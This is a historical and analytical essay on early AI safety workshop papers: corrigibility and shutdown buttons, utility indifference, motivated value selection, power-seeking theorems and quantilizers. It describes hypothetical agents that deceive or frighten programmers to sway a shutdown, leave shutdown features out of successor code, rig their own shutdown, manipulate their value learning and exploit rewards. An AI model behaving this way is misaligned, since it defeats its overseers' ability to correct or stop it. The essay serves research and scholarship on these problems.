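3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. This meets the first condition, because after a press the agent can score well only by shutting down. The problem arises before then, while the agent can still influence whether anyone will press.

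In this example, an agent has three plans. It can work honestly, which is worth 10 under N if nobody interferes, with a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. It can put some effort into deceiving them, which lowers the value of its work to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. Or it can put the same effort into alarming them, which raises the chance to 90%. The last three columns show the agent's expected score when a shutdown is worth 0, 20 or 10 under S.

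| Plan | Worth if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Deceive the programmers | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Alarm the programmers | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

The agent does best by deception if a shutdown is worth nothing to it, and by frightening its makers if a shutdown is worth 20. Soares and colleagues pointed out that the second case could be dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that somebody would press it.

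The agent does best by working honestly when a shutdown is worth exactly what it could have achieved by carrying on, which here is 10. In this example, any value between 7.75 and 10.25 also works, because manipulation loses the agent some utility. As that loss gets smaller, the safe range shrinks towards 10.

The value of shutting down has to change with the agent's circumstances. If it is fixed at 10, an agent that wins a lottery and can now achieve 1,000 by carrying on has a strong reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If the agent's prospects instead fall to 2, it has a reason to get itself shut down.

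### Armstrong's idea of indifference

Armstrong had been working on a solution since 2010. In *Utility indifference*, an FHI technical report, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it had turned against people. An intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator worked.

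In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) explained why he chose to change what the AI valued and leave its beliefs alone. Other people had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. He objected that "nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that a very intelligent machine with a false belief might behave unpredictably.

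In his method, the button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, and a random process either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers make blocking extremely unlikely, so that the button works in practice. They then give each possible world in which the signal gets through the same utility as the world that differs from it only in that the signal was blocked. If the AI would achieve a utility of 10 in the world where the signal is blocked, it also scores 10 in the matching world where it shuts down.

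Such an AI behaves as if it were certain that the signal would never get through, even though it assigns a very high probability to the signal getting through. The designers need to define only the random event and don't have to understand the rest of the AI's utility function. But the AI has no reason to protect the button and may take it apart for materials. Armstrong therefore thought designers would have to combine indifference with more active precautions.

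He also applied the idea to an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might word its answers to manipulate the people who read them. Its designers could pass each answer through a process with a tiny chance of erasing it, and make the oracle value every outcome as though the answer had been erased. The oracle would then gain nothing from influencing readers.

This use appears in a LessWrong post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, where someone, evidently Armstrong, compared it with altering the AI's beliefs. An oracle with altered beliefs would see an event it considered impossible every time somebody read its answer, which was "probably not a healthy thing for an AI". A later post, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, drew attention to the technical report. The poster believed nobody had yet linked to it on LessWrong.

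### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues adapted indifference to their model by adding a term to the shutdown function. For each first action a, the term is

f(a) = (expected N if nobody presses, given a) − (expected S if somebody presses, given a)

After a press, the agent's utility is S + f(a). The first part of f is a bonus equal to the utility the agent expected without a press, so the agent loses nothing by being shut down. The second part cancels whatever the agent would have gained from S, so it gains nothing from a shutdown either.

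Suppose again that honest work is worth 10, and that shutting down is worth 2 under S. The compensating term is 10 − 2 = 8, so a shutdown is worth 2 + 8 = 10 in total. If the value the agent expects without a press rises to 1,000, the term becomes 998 and a shutdown is worth 1,000. A longer model would need a separate adjustment for every possible history, but the principle would be the same.

The chance of a press now makes no difference to the agent. Honest work scores 10 in both cases, while deceiving or alarming the programmers scores 9 in both, so the agent works honestly. Soares and colleagues proved in general that, before the agent knows whether anyone has pressed the button, it chooses exactly as an ordinary N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press it. It won't give up anything, however little, merely to change the probability of a press.

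The term also doesn't change how the agent behaves after the button is pressed. By then the agent has already taken its first action, so f(a) adds the same amount to every remaining option. The agent therefore picks the option with the highest value under S and shuts down.

This seems to meet the first three conditions, and perhaps the fifth, but Soares and colleagues showed that the agent can still go badly wrong.

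### The machinery and the coin

In their first example, the agent has to write software for heavy machinery on a construction project, and could include a feature that halts the machines safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose the project is worth 10 without this feature and 9.9 with it, because the feature takes a little time to write. If somebody presses the button, S is 0 when the machines stop and −1,000 when they keep running.

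| Software | N if nobody presses | S after a press | Compensating term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the feature out because the compensating term fully offsets the penalty for runaway machines, however severe it is. The same reasoning applies when the agent writes a successor or rewrites its own code, so the design fails the fourth condition completely. Soares and colleagues considered this difficult to fix, because indifference works by offsetting the agent's losses.

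Their second example is a coin toss. Under N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch, or it can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10. The compensating term gives the agent the same amount after a press, so the agent scores 10 whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm.

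With the arm in place, the coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent has arranged to be compensated as if tails were impossible. It could do the same with a lottery ticket, staking everything on a win and shutting itself down if it loses. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointment, so that the programmers would press the button. If people tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, it would have a reason to change their habits. The design therefore violates the second and third conditions too.

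Soares and colleagues compared this behaviour to "managing the news". The philosopher David Lewis had used that phrase to criticise evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. They suggested that the agent might do better if it considered what its action would cause, instead of what it could infer from an unpressed button, but left the details to later work.

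Armstrong's chance event is one way to do this. In *Indifference utility functions*, a later post, the compensation equals what the agent would expect if somebody had pressed the button and the signal had failed. In the coin example, the arm presses the button only after tails, and a failed signal leaves the agent with tails, which is worth nothing. Building the arm then scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent no longer gains anything from the trick.

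The two Austin papers disagree about whether Armstrong's version of indifference leaves an agent with no interest in preserving its correction mechanism. Soares and colleagues wrote that it avoids this problem, but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and so accept bad gambles. Armstrong's own paper lists the problem as an issue that "a small tweak" might resolve. His more cautious account seems right. He proved that his agent acts purely on its old utility function until the moment of change, so it has no reason to spend any time on a feature that matters only afterwards.

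Two further difficulties do not depend on indifference. The fourth and fifth conditions conflict, because an agent that only maximises N will not use any resources to keep its machines obedient. Somebody has to decide how much it should use, and "whatever it takes" is a poor answer because the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

S is also hard to write. An agent that stopped abruptly while constructing a building might endanger people nearby. If it had to dismantle its work first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days.

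Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all five conditions and that the problem was "wide open". They suspected that the eventual solution would not resemble a combination of two utility functions. This is unusually frank for a paper that introduces a concept. The paper is also easier to check than most of the Oxford articles. Müller had worried that research on future AI had no accepted methods, but a reader can check these proofs in an afternoon and test any proposed solution against the machinery and the coin.

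However, the proofs apply only to agents that maximise expected utility, and Müller had also doubted that a superintelligence must be an agent with goals. The paper discusses dropping the expected-utility assumption but does not suggest what could replace it.

Dennis, a listener from outside the circle, described the paper as being about AI systems that learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would make them choose an apparently lower-scoring option. Dennis did not mention superintelligence or a machine that deceives its makers, and treated the problem as a drawback of putting everything into one utility function, which was the practical question the audience had raised about the Liverpool filter. This is modest evidence that the workshop did more than gather people who already agreed.

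### Why an agent might prefer not to ask

Armstrong's own paper was about teaching a machine values rather than switching it off. An agent that is still learning values already has some, and these affect what it is willing to learn. A capable agent might question people when they are tired, phrase its questions to get the answers it wants, or bribe or threaten the person replying. Armstrong called this motivated value selection.

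His main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent does not know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for one point if it is the right thing to do. The agent can also ask its programmers first, and will believe whatever they say.

A badly designed agent judges every outcome by its current values, which are split evenly between cake and death. If it doesn't ask which is right, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent doesn't ask.

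Armstrong's first correction makes the agent judge each possible future by the values it would hold in that future. After hearing "cake", it will be sure that a cake is worth one point, and after hearing "death", it will be sure that three deaths are worth three points. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than the 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

That is not enough if the agent can guess the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant would still lead to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would have the opposite incentive and might give up a lot to get somebody to say "cake".

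The agent's fault is that it keeps an opinion it already expects to give up. Armstrong compared this with a rule about ordinary beliefs, citing the LessWrong post "Conservation of Expected Evidence". Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance of having some illness and expects a test to come back positive half the time. If a positive result would raise the figure to 80%, a negative one must lower it to 20%, because the average has to stay at 50%. A patient who already knows that the test will raise the figure to 80% should believe 80% now.

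Armstrong applied the same rule to values and called it "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each set of values later must equal the probability it gives that set now. Under this rule, an agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already be convinced that cake is right. It will bake one whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

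Armstrong then found a case in which an agent can follow this rule and still prefer not to learn which option is right. Suppose one option is easy, so the agent can produce three, and the other is hard, so it can produce only one. The agent doesn't yet know which is which, but it will find out before acting. If it asks nothing about values, it will choose the easy option and expect a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects the programmers to say that the hard option is the right one, it would prefer not to hear this, because it would then produce one of whatever is hard and score only 1. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the agent has not broken the rule.

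He therefore strengthened the condition so that the rule must hold given any fact h:

expected future probability that u is correct, given h and action a = present probability that u is correct, given h

Here u is any utility function the agent is considering. In the example, let h be "death is easy". If the agent knows that the programmers would rule out the easy option, it must already assign zero probability to death being right, given that death is easy. It will then choose the hard option whether or not it asks, so it no longer gains anything by staying ignorant.

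An agent that meets this condition and judges each future by the values it would have then never gains, on average, by manipulating what it learns. As far as Armstrong knew, nobody had stated the condition before. But he did not know how to build an agent that satisfied it, and he thought the condition might be too strong to be useful. It also does not depend on whether the programmers' answers are any good. He called getting an agent to converge on values that suit human beings a "much bigger" part of the problem.

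### Changing values without a struggle

Armstrong's alternative was to drop the probabilities and use indifference again. The agent maximises one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to adopt another, v. At that point, its designers have arranged for it to receive a compensating amount as well. Apart from constants left over from earlier changes, its new utility is

v − (expected v if the change goes through) + (expected u if the change fails)

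If the agent expected to achieve 8 by keeping u, and expects to achieve 3 under v, it now maximises v − 3 + 8. It expects a total of 8 either way, so it has no reason to resist the change or cause it. The added numbers are constants, so they don't affect what it does next. Armstrong proved that the agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v after it. It can still resist changes from anyone outside the approved process, which is presumably what its makers would want.

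The drawback is that the agent cannot plan for a change in its own values. Suppose it can gain 5 units of u today or 7 next week, and it knows that its values will change tomorrow. It waits for the 7, because it plans as if it were going to keep u. By next week it no longer cares about u, so it never collects anything. It would also destroy something it will soon value greatly if doing so brought a tiny gain under its present values. Armstrong accepted that this might be undesirable, but indifference requires it, because an agent that protected what it was going to value would no longer be neutral about which values it received.

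The agent also has no incentive to learn. Designers could add a preference for learning about values, which would make sense early in its training. That would upset the balance, but Armstrong argued that they could at least calculate the effect.

### Where the two papers came from

Armstrong's paper has the clearer link to LessWrong. Its central condition is a version of a principle he credited to a specific post there, so the paper counts as having originated on the forum. Its second half returns to his 2010 work on indifference.

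"Corrigibility" is harder to classify. The technique it examines appears in both Armstrong's FHI report and his LessWrong post on indifference. If he wrote the report first, the idea began as institutional research that he then discussed on the forum. The five conditions and the counterexamples are also a large part of the paper's contribution, and they have no known source in an earlier post. The case for counting the paper as forum-born is therefore weaker, but it still seems reasonable because Armstrong worked out the technique partly on the forum.

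By that count, two of the fourteen Austin papers originated on LessWrong, compared with one of the twelve Oxford pieces. The papers by Sotala, Hibbard and Tegmark have no known source in an earlier post. The other nine came from authors working on robotics, computing, education and policy, and nothing connects their main ideas with LessWrong.

Armstrong's acknowledgements give some idea of who had checked his argument before the workshop. He thanked seventeen people, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein, Muehlhauser and Sotala. They were well qualified to find mistakes in it, but most already belonged to the circle around MIRI and FHI.

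## The second workshop, Phoenix, February 2016

AAAI's second workshop on the subject, now called AI, Ethics, and Society, took place in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016, at the start of that year's conference. At the first workshop, in Austin, most participants from outside MIRI and FHI had presented work on robots, jobs or teaching. In Phoenix, projects on AI safety filled a whole afternoon. Most of the speakers were academics from outside the circle around MIRI and FHI, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was funding their research.

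### The grants and the afternoon

FLI, a nonprofit founded in 2014, gave grants for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The recipients included Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, and academics in machine learning, robotics and computer security who had no known connection with LessWrong.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), published in January, gave a tentative schedule in which Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, would give a talk and join the closing panel. Conn's account for the institute four days after the event, *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (2016), did not mention Russell in either role. It named eleven afternoon speakers: Vincent Conitzer, Stefano Ermon, Fuxin Li, Francesca Rossi, Benjamin Rubinstein, Jacob Steinhardt, Bas Steunebrink, Manuela Veloso, Brian Ziebart, Paul Christiano and Soares. Only Soares of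 them worked for MIRI or FHI, though Christiano had long taken part in discussions on LessWrong.

Some of the research concerned systems already in use. Li explained that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make image-recognition software misidentify what it shows, and he was looking for ways to limit such errors. Rubinstein studied how small changes to one face can make a system confuse it with another. Machine-learning researchers could already test both problems, which gave them a reason to care about safety whatever they thought about superintelligence.

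The grants therefore changed who attended, but the speakers' presence is weak evidence that MIRI's arguments had persuaded them. FLI was funding their research, and an academic could accept the money for work on image recognition without expecting a machine to resist its makers. FLI had also planned to open the afternoon with remarks on the importance of its grants programme.

### Choosing the papers

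Like the Austin collection, the papers appeared separately from the main conference proceedings, as AAAI Technical Report WS-16-02. dblp lists eleven papers and seven editors, among them Walsh, Russell, Sven Koenig and Benjamin Kuipers. Kuipers, who had spoken at FHI's first Oxford conference in 2011, also wrote one of the papers. The tentative schedule lists talks for five of the papers and a poster session of about an hour for the other six.

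It is unclear how the editors reviewed submissions. FLI's announcement mentions submitted papers and invited talks but no refereeing, and nobody seems to have published the number of rejections. AAAI had let the organisers decide how to review papers in 2015 and probably did so again. One paper, on why AI systems might seek resources, repeatedly refers to a "section" without giving its number. The missing numbers suggest light editing at most, although a referee could have checked the argument carefully and ignored the formatting.

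Two talks on the morning schedule have no paper in the report, one by Joanna Bryson on whether AI systems deserve moral concern and one by Walsh on the singularity. The list on AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* page omits them too. Walsh put a written version of his talk online a week later, and at least one later author cited it as a paper from the workshop. A reader of that citation would reasonably assume the editors had selected and published it with the others.

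### Why an agent might take resources

Omohundro had argued that even a chess machine would try to acquire computing power and protect itself. Bostrom called such aims convergent instrumental goals because they are useful for many final goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the argument into theorems. MIRI's November announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes Tsvi Benson-Tilsen as a MIRI associate and a doctoral candidate at Berkeley.

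In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and its choices there depend on the resources it assigns to that region. An action may use up resources, preserve them or produce more. Energy and matter are resources, and so is technology, because having a machine makes new actions possible. The agent places a value on the final state of each region and always follows the plan with the highest total value.

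An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked when such an agent would still take something from the region. They used the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that brings in new resources without any permanent cost, much as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. They proved three results:

- **The agent may take resources.** If a cheap lunch in the region is compatible with some best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources there. Adding the lunch to the original plan changes nothing that the agent cares about, so the total stays the same.
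- **The agent must take resources if they help elsewhere.** Suppose it can score at most 100 in the other regions without outside resources, but 130 with resources from this one. Any plan that takes nothing from the region scores at most 100, so it cannot be the best.
- **Caring a little about the region does not protect it.** If events in the region can change the agent's score by at most 20, the agent could lose all 20 and still come out 10 ahead. If they can change it by 40, the theorem no longer gives an answer.

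The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would find the theorems trivial. The proofs are useful because a critic now has to identify an assumption to reject.

They illustrated the results with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X and gaining one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them differently in different regions.

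Suppose people live in region H, which starts as 0110, and they like it that way. Region W starts as 0000, a 1 in W is worth one point, and the agent begins with no energy. The table shows the agent's best plan for three different values of a 1 in H.

| Value of a 1 in H | Final state of H | Final state of W | Score | Best score if it leaves H alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2 |
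| 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 | 6 |

An agent that doesn't care about the region H, or cares only a little, burns all of it for energy. An agent that cares a lot fills it with 1s. The inhabitants lose their 0110 in all three cases because the agent's preferences about H differ from theirs.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer several critics. Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so abundant in space that a powerful AI would leave people alone. They replied that an agent with plenty of energy elsewhere still gains by taking more, unless taking it uses more than it yields. On Earth, each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds about another hundred million. Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation is useful to them. In the model, an agent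 cooperates only while trade brings it more than force would.

In their answer to Waser, they conceded that trade might well be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people if it was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The danger therefore depends on an AI first gaining a large advantage, and the theorems do not show how likely that is.

The second theorem is also weaker than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". It guarantees only that an agent takes something, so an agent that needed one apple from the region and took only that would satisfy it. The agent in the toy world takes nearly everything because every extra bit of energy is useful to it.

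The paper shows what happens when an agent has little interest in a region and can profit from its resources. It does not establish how many goals would put an agent in that position. Concluding that most AI systems would behave this way therefore requires a separate argument about the goals designers might choose, namely that most of them would. Human values are complicated, so a randomly chosen goal would be very unlikely to match them, but designers do not choose goals at random.

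Benson-Tilsen and Soares explained that the model leaves out much else. Its agent finds the best possible plan and correctly predicts the results, which no real system can do. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent is outside the world, so the model can represent damage to the agent, and hence self-preservation, only crudely. The model can include rival agents only if its agent can predict what they will do.

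Philosophers have since examined this kind of argument more closely. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* counts the Phoenix paper among several attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises the claim differently and concludes that it contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction. That seems a fair verdict on the Phoenix paper too. The paper establishes that such an agent's indifference to people does not protect them from it, but does not settle whether anyone will build one.

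One reader of the formal version wrote in the forum post *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* that they were surprised anyone had proved the idea even in a toy model, and that the result had slightly raised their estimate of the risk from AI.

### Quantilizers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares saw two ways to avoid the problem. Designers could give a powerful agent exactly the right goal, or build something other than a maximising agent. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI research fellow, took the second approach in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization".

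The economist Herbert Simon had already suggested in 1956 that an agent could accept any plan that was good enough. The drawback is that building a powerful maximiser and letting it do the work may be good enough. Taylor's agent chooses more cautiously. It needs a utility function, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if someone acted in an ordinary way. The base distribution might, for example, describe what a person would do in the same situation. The agent then follows these steps:

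1. It ranks the possible actions by expected utility.
2. It starts with the best action and works down the list until the actions it has included make up a fraction q of the base probability.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, keeping their relative probabilities.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always choosing the best action that has a nonzero probability under the base distribution.

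The main safety result follows from the last step. The actions on the shortlist originally had a total probability of q, and the agent has to scale them up to a total of 1, so it divides each probability by q. All other actions get a probability of 0. An action on the borderline may get part of its share. For every action a, therefore,

quantilizer's probability of a ≤ (base probability of a) / q

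Now suppose each action has a hidden cost, which may be zero but is never negative, and which the designers left out of the utility function. To find the expected cost, multiply each action's probability by its cost and add up the results. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so the total cannot have either:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q

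The designers only need a base distribution whose expected harm would still be tolerable if multiplied by 1/q. They don't need to know which actions are harmful, or why. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's article, puts the limit at 10 times the base distribution's expected harm when q is 0.1, and 100 times when q is 0.01.

Suppose a stock-trading program's utility function counts only profit. Suppose also that one in a million of the strategies human traders would choose causes a market crash that does $1 billion of damage to other people, and that no other strategy does any harm. The crash strategy is the most profitable one.

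| Program | Chance of choosing the crash strategy | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates human traders (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain | $1 billion |

In the worst case, the quantilizer raises the expected damage by $99,000 compared with imitation. It is then worth using only if strategies from the top 1% earn, on average, at least that much more than ordinary ones. If the harmful strategy were unprofitable, it would not be on the shortlist, so the quantilizer would never choose it.

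Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same guarantee. A program that gives any action more than 1/q times its base probability will exceed the limit if that action carries all the hidden cost. To stay within the limit whatever the costs are, a program must therefore give every action at most 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer does as well as possible under this rule because it gives the best actions as much probability as the rule allows.

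This result counts against a more obvious design, in which an agent maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post by Ryan Carey, explains that such an agent still tends to settle on one action. If that action does great hidden harm, the agent causes that harm every time. A quantilizer limits the damage by choosing randomly among the better actions.

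Quantilizing may also reduce the danger that Benson-Tilsen and Soares described. If an ordinary person would almost never respond to a task by seizing resources or building a maximiser, a quantilizer will seldom do so either. This holds only if the person's chance of doing so is very small, because a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions can be up to 100 times as likely to do it.

### Where the guarantee runs out

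A quantilizer's safety depends mostly on the choice of base distribution. A distribution drawn from human behaviour is no safer than people are, and a quantilizer can multiply the probability of their rare disasters. Ordinary actions may also have enormous but unpredictable effects, some good and some bad, which roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer could multiply the bad effects and lose the good ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, specified that the safety guarantee requires an upper limit on how much good the utility function fails to count. If neither the uncounted good nor the uncounted harm is limited, only plain imitation offers any guarantee.

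Repeated decisions cause a different problem. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes two choices, and harm occurs only if both turn out a certain way. Each choice can multiply the probability of harm by 100, so together they can multiply it by 10,000. Five such choices could multiply it by ten billion. If each decision has its own harm and the harms add up, the total stays within 100 times the base level, but designers can't always know whether this is the case.

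Taylor gave the example of a program that buys or sells one share every minute. Either action is normal on its own. But if another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and ran the record as software, a million trades could encode a dangerous program.

The agent could instead quantilize over complete plans, each covering every decision. That would restore the original limit, but picking from the top 1% of plans for a million decisions allows much less improvement per decision. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy (2018) developed a version for sequences of decisions, essentially by generalising the case in which the costs are independent, and gave an algorithm that computes it in a reasonable time. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

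Other researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) suggested that a quantilizing agent might be less likely to tamper with its own rewards, since tampering may require a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. They described this as speculation.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to escape from a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel as far as it could without falling but was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, Carey wanted a high score without the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people making 901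 attempts at the car task, 3,835 at the hopping task and 380 at pinball.

Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the stated reward in all three tasks and did badly by the real standard. Quantilizers beat it every time. Compared with a program that simply imitated the players, they did clearly better in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, one of the tasks where they did worse, so the results do not follow the theory closely. This may be partly because the quantilizers had only samples of human play and could only approximate the correct probabilities. The experiments support Taylor's warning about maximisers more strongly than they support choosing quantilizers over imitation.

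### The other papers and where they came from

Four of the eleven papers were about AI risk and had an author with past or present ties to MIRI: Taylor's, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, Sotala's, and Yampolskiy's. Armstrong's Austin paper had covered how to stop an agent from manipulating what it learns about values, but left open what those values are. Sotala's "Defining Human Values for Value Learners" takes up that question. Yampolskiy's "Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous.

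Brundage's "Modeling Progress in AI" is about how to describe and measure the field's progress. It is related to the forecasting work of Armstrong and Sotala, which relied on people's predictions, whereas a model of progress would give forecasters something to check besides each other's opinions.

The rest of the collection was closer to these subjects than the corresponding Austin papers had been. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison wrote about using stories to teach human values to artificial agents. David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. Aaron Isaksen and three co-authors used the word "superintelligence" in the title of a paper about playing games. These titles suggest that people outside MIRI's circle were now interested in some of its questions, though they may have reached them independently. Kuipers wrote on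 morality for robots, Jason Wilson and two colleagues on relationships between people and robots, and Emanuelle Burton and her co-authors from the Austin workshop again wrote about teaching ethics through science fiction.

Only Taylor's paper counts as originating on LessWrong. The site's *Quantilization* page lists a post by Taylor dated 28 September 2015, more than four months before the workshop. The post's title already states the result that quantilizers maximise expected utility under a limit on cost. A second post followed in January. Taylor may have been writing the paper when she published the first post, so perhaps she thought of the argument elsewhere and tried it out on the forum.

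Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom, and they credited the core idea for their model to Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. No earlier post is known to be the source of their paper, or of nine of the other ten. That leaves one paper out of eleven that began on the forum, compared with two out of fourteen at Austin.

### Walsh and the intelligence explosion

Walsh's talk caused the most argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had predicted that a machine that could design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Walsh expected machines to surpass people, but doubted that such an explosion would follow.

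According to Conn, Walsh argued that human knowledge has grown enormously, but learning a new language is as hard as it ever was. If people have not discovered how to make themselves learn faster, he saw no reason to assume that machines would. He finished with two dangers that don't depend on an intelligence explosion, autonomous weapons and job losses.

Walsh (2016) set out six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, and Yampolskiy (2017) answered each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

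| Subject | Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. | Nobody has tried it with thousands of years of training. |
| The human level | Nothing suggests that human intelligence is a tipping point. | People can in principle carry out any computation, so the human level may be special. |
| Self-improvement | Being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. | A machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. |
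| Diminishing returns | Early gains are easy and later ones hard, so total improvement may have a ceiling. | Gains can shrink forever and still add up without limit. |
| Physical and other limits | Intelligence may have a maximum, perhaps not far above ours. | Any maximum may be too remote to matter. |
| Hard problems | No amount of intelligence solves an unsolvable problem. | A superintelligence doesn't need to solve those. |

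The argument about self-improvement is the most serious of the six, and Yampolskiy called it probably the strongest. Walsh pointed out in 2016 that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but that people, not deep learning, had improved deep learning itself. Yampolskiy's reply assumes a machine that already outperforms people in every field, including AI research, so it doesn't explain how such a machine would come about. He also accepted that nobody knew whether the necessary improvements were possible.

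The disagreement about diminishing returns is easier to settle. If a machine starts with an intelligence of 100, on some agreed scale, and each generation gains half as much as the one before (50, then 25, then 12.5), it will never reach 200. In Yampolskiy's counterexample, the gains are 100 divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, or about 50, 33, 25 and 20. These gains also shrink, but their total eventually passes any figure.

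So diminishing returns don't prove there is a ceiling. But at that rate, the machine would need more than 12,000 generations to become ten times as intelligent as at the start. Nobody would call this an explosion unless later generations arrived much more quickly, so the example doesn't refute Walsh's main conclusion. Neither man had evidence about which series, if either, real AI systems would follow.

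Audience members argued with Walsh during and after his talk. Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI founder who had spoken at Austin, made people laugh by pointing out that Walsh was saying a singularity might not happen, while the audience was saying it might. He called these "two perfectly consistent viewpoints" and added that as long as nobody knows, it is sensible to do research and plan ahead.

Tegmark was right about the logic, and Walsh also wanted people to start planning for the effects of AI. But the reply doesn't address how likely an explosion is. People who put the chance at 1% and at 60% can both say that it might happen, but they would probably disagree about how much to spend on it and what to study first. Still, much of the work in Phoenix doesn't depend on that probability. A quantilizer is meant for any agent powerful enough to find harmful shortcuts, whether it became powerful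 in a week or over forty years.

Walsh was an unusual sceptic because he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, had helped to write an open letter against autonomous weapons, and had edited the papers from both AAAI workshops. He disputed one step in the argument for AI risk. A researcher who thought that general AI was centuries away, or that the whole subject was a distraction, would have been a harder test, but Conn reported no such objection.

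Walsh wrote that the singularity had received more debate outside mainstream AI than within it, partly because many of its proponents were outsiders and partly because people associated it with ideas such as life extension. Yet his audience at a conference of AI researchers was ready to defend the intelligence explosion. The workshop probably attracted people who already took the idea seriously, although those who spoke up may not have been typical.

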